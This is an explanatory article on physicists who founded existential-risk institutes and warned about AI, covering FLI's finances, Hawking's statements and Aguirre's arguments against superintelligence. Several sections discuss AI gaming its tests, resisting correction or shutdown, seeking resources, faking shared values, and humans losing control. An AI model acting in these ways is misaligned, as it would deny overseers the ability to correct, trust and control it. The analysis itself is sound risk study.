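# Physicists as founders and public voices of concern about existential risk from AI

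## The physicists, the bodies they founded and the claims in dispute

Since 2012 a small group of physicists and astronomers has helped to found institutes that study threats to humanity's survival, and some have become the best-known public voices warning about advanced artificial intelligence. The most prominent are the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the theoretical physicist Stephen Hawking and the astrophysicist Martin Rees. None of them was an AI researcher when he took up the subject, although Tegmark later became one. With allies from philosophy, computing and business, they have awarded research grants, held conferences, organised open letters and lobbied governments. Critics doubt that expertise about the early universe carries over to AI, and the physicists themselves disagree about how much weight to give AI relative to the century's other dangers.

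### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some writers compare it with an ordinary adult and others with the best professionals, so a claim that AGI is near means little unless the reader knows which definition is meant. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

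In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how AI might improve rapidly in an intelligence explosion. Designing AI is itself a cognitive task, so a system that did it as well as its makers could help to design a better successor, which could help to design a better one again. For growth to be rapid, each generation's gain must be large enough to speed up the next. Growth levels off if new ideas become harder to find faster than the systems become better at finding them, or if chips, electricity and slow experiments limit the pace.

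Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is difficult because developers reward behaviour that they can measure, which may not be the behaviour they want. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests. This fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but the physicists worry that a superintelligence with the same fault might be able to stop anyone from correcting it.

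### The people

Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, studied economics and engineering physics in Sweden and took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994. He made his name in precision cosmology, fitting models of the universe to maps of galaxies and measurements of the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang). He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2004 and turned to machine learning in the 2010s, after some 25 years of work on cosmology and quantum information. He was an outsider to AI in 2014 but is much less of one now. In 2024 he co-authored the paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a type of neural network whose workings should be easier for researchers to understand. In July 2026 the American news programme Democracy Now! introduced him in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* first as an "AI researcher" and then as a physics professor.

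Aguirre, an American born in 1973, earned his doctorate at Harvard and has worked on the early universe, black holes and the first stars. He is an adjunct professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He and Tegmark also collaborated on physics, including a 2011 paper on how to interpret quantum mechanics in an infinite universe. In 2015 he co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting website, with the astronomer Greg Laughlin.

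Hawking, at Cambridge, showed in the 1970s that black holes should emit radiation, and was probably the most famous scientist alive by the time he spoke about AI. He died in March 2018. Rees, also at Cambridge, works on galaxies and black holes. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010. A fifth physicist, Frank Wilczek of MIT, appears less often. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, and in 2014 he wrote a newspaper article on AI with Hawking, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

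Some of the non-physicists they worked with also have a background in physics. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Kazaa and Skype, has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu and wrote his thesis on interstellar travel by warping spacetime. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, took his first degree in physics. Huw Price is a philosopher who has written mainly about time and physics. Viktoriya Krakovna, by contrast, trained as a statistician and is a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, is a psychologist. The group therefore always included AI researchers, but the people the public recognised were physicists.

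### From a physics institute to institutes on risk

The first of these bodies was founded before anyone in the group was campaigning about AI. Schwarzschild reported in *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005) that Tegmark launched the institute of that name (FQXi) in October 2005 to fund physics and cosmology too unconventional for government funders. The John Templeton Foundation, which promotes reconciliation between science and religion, promised about $6 million over four years for research grants, small travel and workshop grants, international conferences and essay contests. The institute's *About Us* page dates its founding to 2006, names Tegmark and Aguirre as joint founders and puts its grants so far at more than $29 million.

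Physicists questioned the Templeton funding from the start. In *The Foundational Questions Institute*, Carroll introduced a guest post by Aguirre and wrote that the idea sounded good but that he and others had doubts about taking Templeton's money. Tegmark had already told Schwarzschild that the choice of grantees would be "fully independent" of the donor's philosophical and religious interests.

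The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had a different origin. Price met Tallinn at a conference in Copenhagen in 2011, found that he took the danger from AI very seriously, and put him in touch with Rees, who had published a book in 2003 on the possible end of civilisation. The three founded the centre at the University of Cambridge in 2012, with about $200,000 in initial funding from Tallinn. It is an academic research centre that studies engineered pathogens, environmental collapse and nuclear war as well as AI.

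In March 2014 Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It held its launch event at MIT that May, according to the timeline in FLI's *Our history*. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel there with Wilczek, Tallinn, two geneticists and an economist. FLI's stated mission, in its *About us*, is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life. It focuses mostly on AI but also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and unlike the Cambridge centre, it campaigns on these issues.

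The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Price was its first academic director, and Hawking spoke at the opening. The centre studies only AI, including the effects of systems already in use. It works with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, where Russell led the centre's work.

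Several of these bodies share founders. Tallinn and Price each co-founded two of the three risk institutes, and Tegmark and Aguirre founded both FQXi and FLI. Tegmark ran FQXi and FLI at the same time for some years, and Edge's *Max Tegmark* lists him as scientific director of FQXi and president of FLI.

The overlap in method is almost as close. Within about a year of its founding, FLI had held an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico and opened a peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety, which then had few funders. FQXi had used the same methods nine years earlier, funding neglected questions with private money and holding meetings for a scattered field. In 2020 FLI also co-hosted a short-fiction contest. That FLI inherited its methods from FQXi is an inference from who was involved and what they did, but it is hard to see where else the methods would have come from. FLI added political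 work, seeking mass signatures, making films and sending people to lobby legislatures, which a funder of quantum gravity research has little reason to do.

### The Future of Life Institute's money, leadership and staff

FLI was tiny for its first seven years and paid its officers nothing. Elon Musk gave $10 million for its first research grants in 2015, but the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that its own spending didn't reach $3 million in any of those years and was $468,809 in 2020.

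In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large holding of shiba inu, a cryptocurrency that had begun as a joke. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives the usual figure for the gift, $665.8 million, which some reference works list as the institute's endowment. That figure was almost certainly the value of the tokens when FLI received them. FLI's filing for 2021 reports contributions of $670.5 million and a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets, which leaves about $547 million. This roughly matches Buterin's recollection, reported in MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), that FLI got about $500 million from the tokens when he had expected it to get $10–25 million.

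Very little of this stayed on FLI's own books. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the filings on ProPublica and, for 2025, from the audited accounts in FLI's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
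| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

Grants to other charities of $372.7 million and investment losses of $150.8 million emptied the account in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* and the accompanying activity statement. At least one of the grants went to a sister organization, the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a directory of funders, lists $162.6 million to establish the foundation. It dates the grant to 2025, which cannot be right because FLI's grants that year totaled only $26.7 million. The filing reproduced by Siviq, a site that compiles tax records, shows that Lightcone received $163.3 million in 2022 and held $147.7 million at the end of that year.

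The money now comes back to FLI a year at a time. In 2025 Lightcone, on whose board Aguirre sits, gave FLI $45.2 million, while all other donors together gave about $37,000. In *Finances*, FLI describes its reserves as "funds functioning as an endowment" and says that it takes nothing from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. The $665.8 million no longer exists as a fund, but FLI's net assets of $4.3 million do not mean it is short of money. It is unclear how much remains across the related bodies, because Siviq's latest filing for Lightcone is for 2022.

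This arrangement means that FLI does not need to please AI companies or seek new donors. It also means that no outside funder can discipline it, so oversight falls to its board, whose five members are all founders. One of them, Tallinn, led the first large investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. FLI says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The institute's judgement came into question in January 2023, when the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation belonging to *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper for which Tegmark's brother had written. Tegmark replied that FLI had rejected the grant after its own checks revealed the paper's positions, long before journalists took an interest.

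Two cosmologists still lead the Future of Life Institute (FLI). By July 2026 its *Our people* page listed Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair, with Tallinn, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark as the other directors. Most of the 38 staff, counting Aguirre, did the ordinary work of an advocacy group. Twenty worked on policy, including specialists in military AI, a representative in Korea and an organiser who builds coalitions with trade unions. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, 58 per cent of it on grants. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than the $5.0 million it spent on payroll. Aguirre also sits on the boards of several sister organisations in Europe, Asia and the United States, and FLI shares costs with others, including the Beneficial AI Foundation, which backs work on mathematical proofs of safety.

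### The positions

Tegmark and Aguirre want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to think that people can control it, and to favour AI built for bounded tasks. Rees treats AI as one of several dangers that deserve attention, along with engineered pathogens and the fragility of interconnected societies, and is more concerned about what people may do with AI than about machines taking over. A third group, which includes many AI researchers, argues that physicists have no special authority on the subject and that their fame has drawn attention to speculative harms at the expense of present ones. Hawking died before the campaign for a ban began, and each side can quote some of his warnings in its support. Much of the dispute concerns questions that evidence can help answer: whether the nuclear scientists who campaigned after 1945 are a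 good model, what the letters, conferences and grants achieved, whether anyone can prove an AI system safe, and whether anyone can forecast when advanced AI will arrive. It is as much an ethical question as an astronomical one whether decisions made now should take into account the vast number of lives that the cosmos might one day hold.

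## Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent AI, 2014 to 2018

Hawking's public statements on AI span about four years. Most are short, and he reused much of the text from one occasion to the next. Together they are more cautious than the one sentence newspapers often quoted, and they contain an argument whose steps a reader can check.

### The article and the interview of 2014

The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine, prompted Hawking's first statement of this period. It opened in April 2014, and Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek used it to argue that nobody should dismiss such machines as mere science fiction. The Huffington Post, an American news site, published their article that month, and the blogger Wei quoted its closing lines in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent published a slightly different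 version in Britain on 1 May, *Stephen Hawking*, under a headline that named only Hawking and not his three co-authors.

The article sorted the effects of AI by how soon they might come. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation. Further ahead, Hawking and his co-authors saw no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Such machines might set off Good's intelligence explosion and outwit markets, inventors and political leaders. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They were just as emphatic about the benefits, which might include an end to war, disease and poverty.

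Hawking and his co-authors complained that almost nobody outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. They asked whether humanity would just promise to leave the lights on if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades. At Cambridge, Moss (2014) announced the article as a call for more research and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes. Tegmark had also just co-founded another, FLI. The newspaper's author notes mentioned neither connection. The complaint was probably accurate, since AI safety had few funders at the time, but it came from people with a stake in expanding this research.

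Hawking made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December 2014, in a BBC interview about his new communication system. Intel had built the system, which used software from the British company Swiftkey that learned from his past writing to suggest his next word, so the interviewer asked him about AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. He also said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. But he didn't mention curing diseases or funding research, which had taken up much of the spring article, so his best-known remark on AI is also his least representative. Nerlich (2023) surveyed British press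 coverage in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* and found that The Sunday Times was still quoting the remark eight months later.

### From Reddit to the posthumous book

Hawking best explained his views in written answers on the discussion site Reddit. Users could submit questions from 27 July 2015, and he answered that October. UPI (2015) reported that he chose words from a screen at about 15 a minute and that the replies took him weeks. Tegmark (2015) republished the answers about AI on FLI's website in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

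A teacher of AI asked Hawking whether the danger was "evil AI" or the unpredictability of complicated code. Hawking agreed that the media had misrepresented him and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He compared humanity to ants in a valley that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, though the engineer has nothing against ants. Hawking refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and told readers to distrust anyone who was sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. He wanted research to begin at once because it might take decades.

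On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge. He began his speech, printed in full in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, by saying that AI might help undo industry's damage to nature and end disease and poverty. He then warned of autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption and, last, an AI that might develop "a will of its own". That phrase fits badly with what he had written on Reddit, that a machine could be dangerous without a will if it had a badly chosen goal and the ability to pursue it. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

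In March 2017 Hawking told The Times that human aggression, combined with modern technology, might destroy everyone through nuclear or biological war. *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* (Abramson, 2017) reported that he suggested some form of world government might control this danger and others, including AI. In April he addressed a technology conference in Beijing by video. He made his most technical claim in the full text, published by the Chinese science outlet zhishifenzi, where he said that existing methods such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and simple utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes) were inadequate for controlling a superintelligence. He also returned to his 2014 remark about the end of the human race, this time giving "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons" as his example. On that reading, he was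 warning about war as much as about machines taking over. He then apologised for frightening his audience.

That November he told the Web Summit in Lisbon that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*). He was more pessimistic in an interview with Wired, which newspapers began reporting in the same weeks. Slashdot's *Stephen Hawking* (2017) reproduced his answer, in which he said that AI development needed to go forward but that he feared AI might replace humans altogether. He reasoned that since people design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that replicates itself, and it will be a new form of life that outperforms humans. His earlier warnings concerned developers who fail to get the goals right, whereas here one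 reckless or malicious person could cause the disaster, and better research by everyone else would not necessarily prevent it.

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out on 16 October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. Much of its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, consists of earlier text: the passages on particles and aliens from the 2014 article, the BBC remark about evolution, the ant analogy from Reddit and parts of the Cambridge speech. Another sentence, on the steady progress of AI research, comes from the open letter on research priorities that he signed in January 2015, according to Computerworld's report on the Beijing address, *Stephen Hawking*. So it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning was his own. The British science writer Michael Brooks found the book's observations on AI "curiously prosaic", in a review quoted by Mind Matters' *Stephen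 Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018). Hawking adds in the chapter that machines will probably become more intelligent than people within a century if their speed and memory go on doubling every year and a half.

### What changed, and what the headlines dropped

Silicon UK's 2016 article *Stephen Hawking* reported on the Cambridge speech and concluded that Hawking seemed to have "mellowed his stance". This is true only in comparison with the BBC interview. The spring article had already said that AI might be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Its list of benefits was also longer than his later ones, which still included an end to disease and poverty but left out an end to war.

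Hawking's attention to economics grew. On Reddit he wrote that everyone could live in luxury if the owners of the machines shared the wealth, but that technology had so far been increasing inequality. In December 2016 he predicted in The Guardian that AI would destroy jobs deep into the middle classes. *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (domain-b, 2017) quotes the passage. In the posthumous chapter, he wrote of automation bringing "both great prosperity and equality", whereas in the 2014 article he had written of wealth and dislocation. He never explained this reversal, and it may be a slip in a text assembled from older ones.

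In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors asked for research, but by the time of his Lisbon speech he was also asking for "best practice and effective management" in every part of AI development, and citing proposals in the European Parliament for rules on robots. Lucy Ingham, who heard the speech, writes in *Stephen Hawking* that he told the audience he was an optimist who believed AI could work in harmony with people. She thought that headlines about doom had hidden a more balanced view.

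Some press coverage emphasized Hawking's warnings over his optimism. The Independent headlined its report on the Reddit answers "Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". The BBC headlined its item on the Cambridge speech "Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI", although the item quoted him as saying that the outcome could go either way. TechRadar used the headline "Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization", but acknowledged in its second paragraph that he had spoken with as much optimism as caution. Domain-b began its quotation from Wired with his fear that AI may replace humans, leaving out his call to go forward with it. But the alarming lines were Hawking's own, and he kept repeating them. In the book, he wrote "I am not so sure" about the optimists' view that people can control the pace of technology for a good while yet.

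### The argument in four premises

Hawking never laid out his case as a formal argument, but the statements fit together as follows.

1. No physical law prevents a machine from out-thinking a human brain.
2. A machine that was better than people at designing AI could redesign itself repeatedly, without their help.
3. Humans could not keep up, because biological evolution is slow.
4. If the machine's goals differed from ours, it would pursue them at our expense, even without malice.

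It follows that building such a machine before anyone knows how to align its goals could end in catastrophe.

The claim Hawking defended at greatest length was that machines could out-think people. His point about particles is good, because the brain is a physical object, evolution had no reason to make it the best possible computer, and nothing in physics makes it the upper limit. The book's other argument, that there is no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain and a computer work, and that evolution rules out any qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a person's, is weaker. Hawking gave no argument for the first step, and the second overlooks that many small changes can add up to a new kind of ability. In Beijing he also cited computers' victories at chess and Go to dispute the view of his colleague Roger Penrose that human understanding involves something no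 computer can reproduce. Penrose could accept those victories and keep his view, since a machine may play a game superbly without understanding anything. The appeal to faster chips is also incomplete, because speed and memory produce intelligence only if someone finds the right programs.

Hawking took the idea of self-improving AI from I. J. Good and mostly asserted it without argument. In his Reddit answers, he placed the threshold at the point where AI becomes better than humans at AI design, and wrote that the result could be machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails. He didn't explain there why each gain should speed up the next. He told the BBC that AI "would" take off, but wrote on Reddit and in his 2018 book that we "may" face an intelligence explosion.

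Hawking's remark about evolution is true, but evolution is the wrong measure of people's ability to compete. People compete with stronger and faster things by using tools and organising themselves, and neither has to wait for natural selection. Hawking's own book even undermines the premise by predicting that genetic engineering will produce superhumans, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reported. Its AI chapter also calls connections between brains and computers the future of communication. A more modest version of the argument still holds: a machine that redesigned itself in weeks would outpace both genetic engineering and legislation, since an edited embryo takes some twenty years to become an adult and legislatures can take years to pass a law.

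Hawking had a real argument for why differing goals would be dangerous, which he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Whatever an extremely intelligent system is trying to achieve, it will achieve more of it if it continues to exist and has more resources. It will therefore probably seek both, and people may lose resources they need. But Hawking hardly argued that the goals would in fact differ. Apart from the Beijing remark about inadequate methods, he left it as an "if". His case is therefore a fairly strong one for precaution, but not a forecast of extinction. The premises also don't support his favourite line that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen, since a disappointing or middling result is compatible with all four.

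### How AI researchers replied

Most replies came within days of the BBC interview, and many were about timing. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, told the news agency AFP that full AI was many decades away and would not come in his lifetime, because machines lacked common sense and performed poorly in messy surroundings. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) collected his view with several others. Ben Medlock, Swiftkey's co-founder, welcomed Hawking's intervention but recalled in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that AI's founders had been far too optimistic about what they could achieve. The four premises contain no date, so these replies do not contradict them. The replies do bear on how urgent the research was, and Hawking answered on Reddit that the research itself might take decades.

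Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher in Paris, objected more directly. He told AFP that Hawking had said the technology would develop independently of humans, and that "there is no data to back this opinion." This was correct as a comment on the self-improvement premise in 2014, but nobody could have had data on a machine that did not exist, and the lack of data was an equally good reason to doubt confident reassurance. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on AI and language at Montpellier, observed that chess programs beat people without being more intelligent than they are. This is a fair reply to Hawking's later use of chess and Go. It is a weaker reply to his overall warning, because a machine that out-planned people in most fields would be dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

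Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University in London, said that machines lack the drive to survive that evolution has wired into people, and that this motivation is key to AI but very difficult to build. A biologist on Reddit similarly argued that AI systems have not gone through billions of years of selection for reproduction, so they need not want to spread. Hawking conceded that a designed machine could have any goals, but replied with Omohundro's argument that survival is useful for nearly all of them. This answers the biologist's objection if the machine pursues goals over time and can plan ahead. Tucker could still object that nobody knew how to build a machine with goals in that sense.

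Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected full AI within a few decades, much sooner than Cohn did, but believed that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". He did not explain how they would, so his optimism was as much an assertion as Hawking's alarm. He also told the BBC that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, sideline us or conceivably destroy us. Hawking used almost the same words in Beijing and Lisbon in 2017, without naming Carpenter, so the two men disagreed more about which outcomes were likely than about which were possible.

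News reports also counted Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, among those who disagreed with Hawking. The college's notice, by Ingram, describes him as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook and links to a video in which he introduces AI. It gives no reason for that outlook and so contains no argument against Hawking's premises.

David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, largely agreed with Hawking. His article for The Conversation, *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (Dowe, 2014), notes that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, gave much the same warning in 1967. Solomonoff did not expect very intelligent machines in the near future, but he thought they would arrive suddenly, perhaps within a month or so, leaving people with all the problems and no experience. As evidence for a rapid take-off, this is only one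 expert's intuition, and Solomonoff himself called it a feeling.

Dowe added that people might lose control even without superintelligence. They were already handing responsibility to machines in air traffic control, share trading and missile guidance, where errors can spread quickly and be hard to trace. He imagined a chain in which software mistranscribes speech, a second program mistranslates the text and the result corrupts another machine's instructions. Such a failure requires none of Hawking's first three premises, which makes it easier to believe, but it is harder to see how it would kill everyone. The AI pioneer Maggie Boden made a similar point at the Cambridge opening in 2016, where Hawking also spoke. She said that AI's limitations present "grave dangers given uncritical use".

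## Tegmark and Aguirre's case against building superintelligence

Hawking warned about machines whose goals differ from ours, but he gave little argument that they would differ, and he left the remedy to others. Tegmark supplied much of that argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Aguirre turned it into a programme for governments in two long texts from 2025. They would lift their proposed ban on superintelligence only if people knew how to control it and had decided together that they wanted it.

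### Goals without malice

Tegmark sorts life by how much of itself it can redesign. He calls a living thing's body its hardware, and its knowledge and skills its software. In Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolution determines both. Humans are Life 2.0: evolution still shapes their hardware, but they redesign much of their software by learning languages, trades and ideas. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could redesign its hardware too, without waiting for evolution. The boundaries are blurred, and Tegmark suggests that people with pacemakers and artificial joints may already be Life 2.1.

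Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and argues that it consists of processing information, in any material. Anything with many stable states can serve as memory. Computing means turning one state of memory into another, and engineers can build any such operation from enough copies of a simple part, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Transistors and neurons can both act as NAND gates. He compares a computation to a wave, which physicists can describe without knowing what liquid it is travelling through. The argument improves on Hawking's remark about particles because it explains why intelligence depends on how particles are arranged rather than on what kind they are. It does not show how hard the right arrangement is to find, and the material still affects speed and energy use.

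In Tegmark's sense, a heat-seeking missile has a goal, because the simplest explanation of its flight is that it is trying to hit something hot. A machine can therefore have a goal without consciousness or ill will. Tegmark imagines a computer game in which a robot scores points only for saving sheep from a wolf. A capable robot will learn to avoid bombs, because it can't save sheep if it is destroyed, and to pick up a gun and a potion that makes it run faster. It learns to protect itself and gather resources even though nobody told it to. This is Omohundro's argument, which Hawking had also used.

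Tegmark goes further than Hawking in explaining why a machine's goals might differ from ours. Developers would have to get a machine to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them, and they could fail at any of these steps. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might take the request literally, without learning what the passenger wanted, and deliver him covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Getting a machine to adopt human goals is difficult because it may be too simple to understand them at first, and soon afterwards clever enough to resist having its own goals changed. Even a goal it has adopted may not last, just as people evolved to reproduce but invented contraception.

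Teaching AI what people want looks easier now than it did in 2017, since language models learn a great deal about it from human writing. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) grants this but sees the real difficulty as getting AI to adopt human values. He compares an advanced AI to a psychopath who knows what others consider wrong but does not care, and who behaves well when it suits him. Developers can train a system to act as if it shared human values, but he thinks they have no method, even in theory, to ensure that it does. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can recognise a test.

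### The dangerous combination

Among powerful AI systems, Aguirre objects to those that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (being very good at them), and he notes that the initials spell AGI. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, but a person decides what to do with the answers. A digital assistant of modest intelligence may act on its own across many tasks without being able to do much damage. Only humans now have all three to a high degree, and a system that had them could replace people, whereas other software assists them.

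Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Tegmark uses the term more loosely. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now! that AGI is AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human, and cited a paper he had co-written, according to which GPT-4 was 27 per cent of the way there and GPT-5 57 per cent. The ban on full AGI that Aguirre calls for would therefore cover fewer systems than a ban based on Tegmark's definition.

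Aguirre allows that autonomous AI at the level of a human expert might be manageable, since the world already contains many capable people who pursue their own goals. He doubts that AI would stay at that level, because developers compete, users who decline the better system fall behind, and the AI could help design its successor. This argument adds commercial pressure to the idea of an intelligence explosion. His case therefore holds even if AI improves itself more slowly than Hawking feared, although people would then have more time to notice what was happening.

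### Why power would pass to the machine

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them, although companies and governments pursue AGI largely because they expect it to make them powerful. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that nobody could have this degree of control over a superintelligence.

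He first argues that if a system has goals of its own, being corrected or shut down would interfere with them, so people could keep control only by beating an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Initial restrictions would delay the loss of control but not prevent it.

Aguirre argues that an obedient system would not solve the problem either. *Keep the Future Human* compares human oversight of such a system to a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, so she can approve their proposals but hardly judge them. For a superintelligence, he compares human control to a fern running General Motors under bylaws that say "do what the fern wants". Competition makes the problem worse, because a general whose enemy lets AI make decisions in seconds can't wait for a committee. Each act of delegation is sensible on its own, but together they leave people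 with few decisions to make.

Delegation is the most convincing part of the case, because it requires no rebellion and people already delegate to weaker systems. The formal argument is less secure, because it relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the study of control systems. In Aguirre's summary, a controller needs as many knobs as the thing it controls has ways to vary. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule. A controller needs enough responses to protect the outcomes that matter, which may be far fewer than the system's possible states. People want something more complicated from a superintelligence than a steady temperature, so the law doesn't show that control is possible, but it doesn't rule it out. Aguirre says only that his conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", and he leaves room for systems built by quite different methods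 with provable safety properties.

He is more critical of the companies' own plan, which is to have each generation of AI help align the next. In the analogy, the fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it, the child writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover might seem to work, but the company would still care for the fern only as much as its executives and shareholders happened to care about ferns. The analogy assumes that something is lost at each step, which is what the companies hope to test, but it does show why success at one step is poor evidence that the whole chain will work.

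### The race

The usual reply is that if one country holds back, a rival will go ahead and win. President Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI is going to win," in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast before interviewing Tegmark. Tegmark answered that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, along with the rest of the world. He said the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why humans are not the ones in the cages at the zoo.

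According to Aguirre, a race to superintelligence can end in four ways: the parties stop, either by agreement or because someone makes them; one wins and prevents the others from catching up; they destroy one another's capacity to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, a party must both arrive first and stop everyone else, and rivals with nuclear weapons would see this coming. They would try to steal or destroy the system, because it would threaten them if the winner could control it and threaten everyone if the winner could not. The conflict would perhaps start with sabotage and end in war.

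This is a good reply because only half of it depends on the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable, but it is weak in that it has to persuade the people in the race. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control, and expects its rivals to protest but not to attack, still has a reason to go on. Aguirre accepts that no participant can safely stop alone. He wants the United States and China each to conclude, for their own reasons, that superintelligence is a bad idea, and then to sign an agreement that both can verify. He offers the precedent of armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which militaries have chosen not to create although they probably could. This precedent is weak because such soldiers would take about twenty years to grow up and might not be much better than ordinary ones. Aguirre also concedes that the world has a poor record of preventing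 major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

### Caps on computing power

Aguirre would base an agreement on measuring computing power, because software can cross a border in seconds while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. The unit of measurement is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.

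He proposes two caps, which governments could adjust. One would start at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) for all the computing that goes into an AI model's output. By his estimate, the leading models of early 2025 had used 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in training, so the cap would have allowed ten to a hundred times as much. Under the accounting rules on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, the total includes the training of any other AI that produced a model's data, so a developer could not avoid the cap by having a huge model teach a small one.

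The other cap, on the computation used to run a system, would start at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ was enough for a model to process text at human speed, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person. Under this cap, then, a system that reasons at length could run no faster than roughly human speed.

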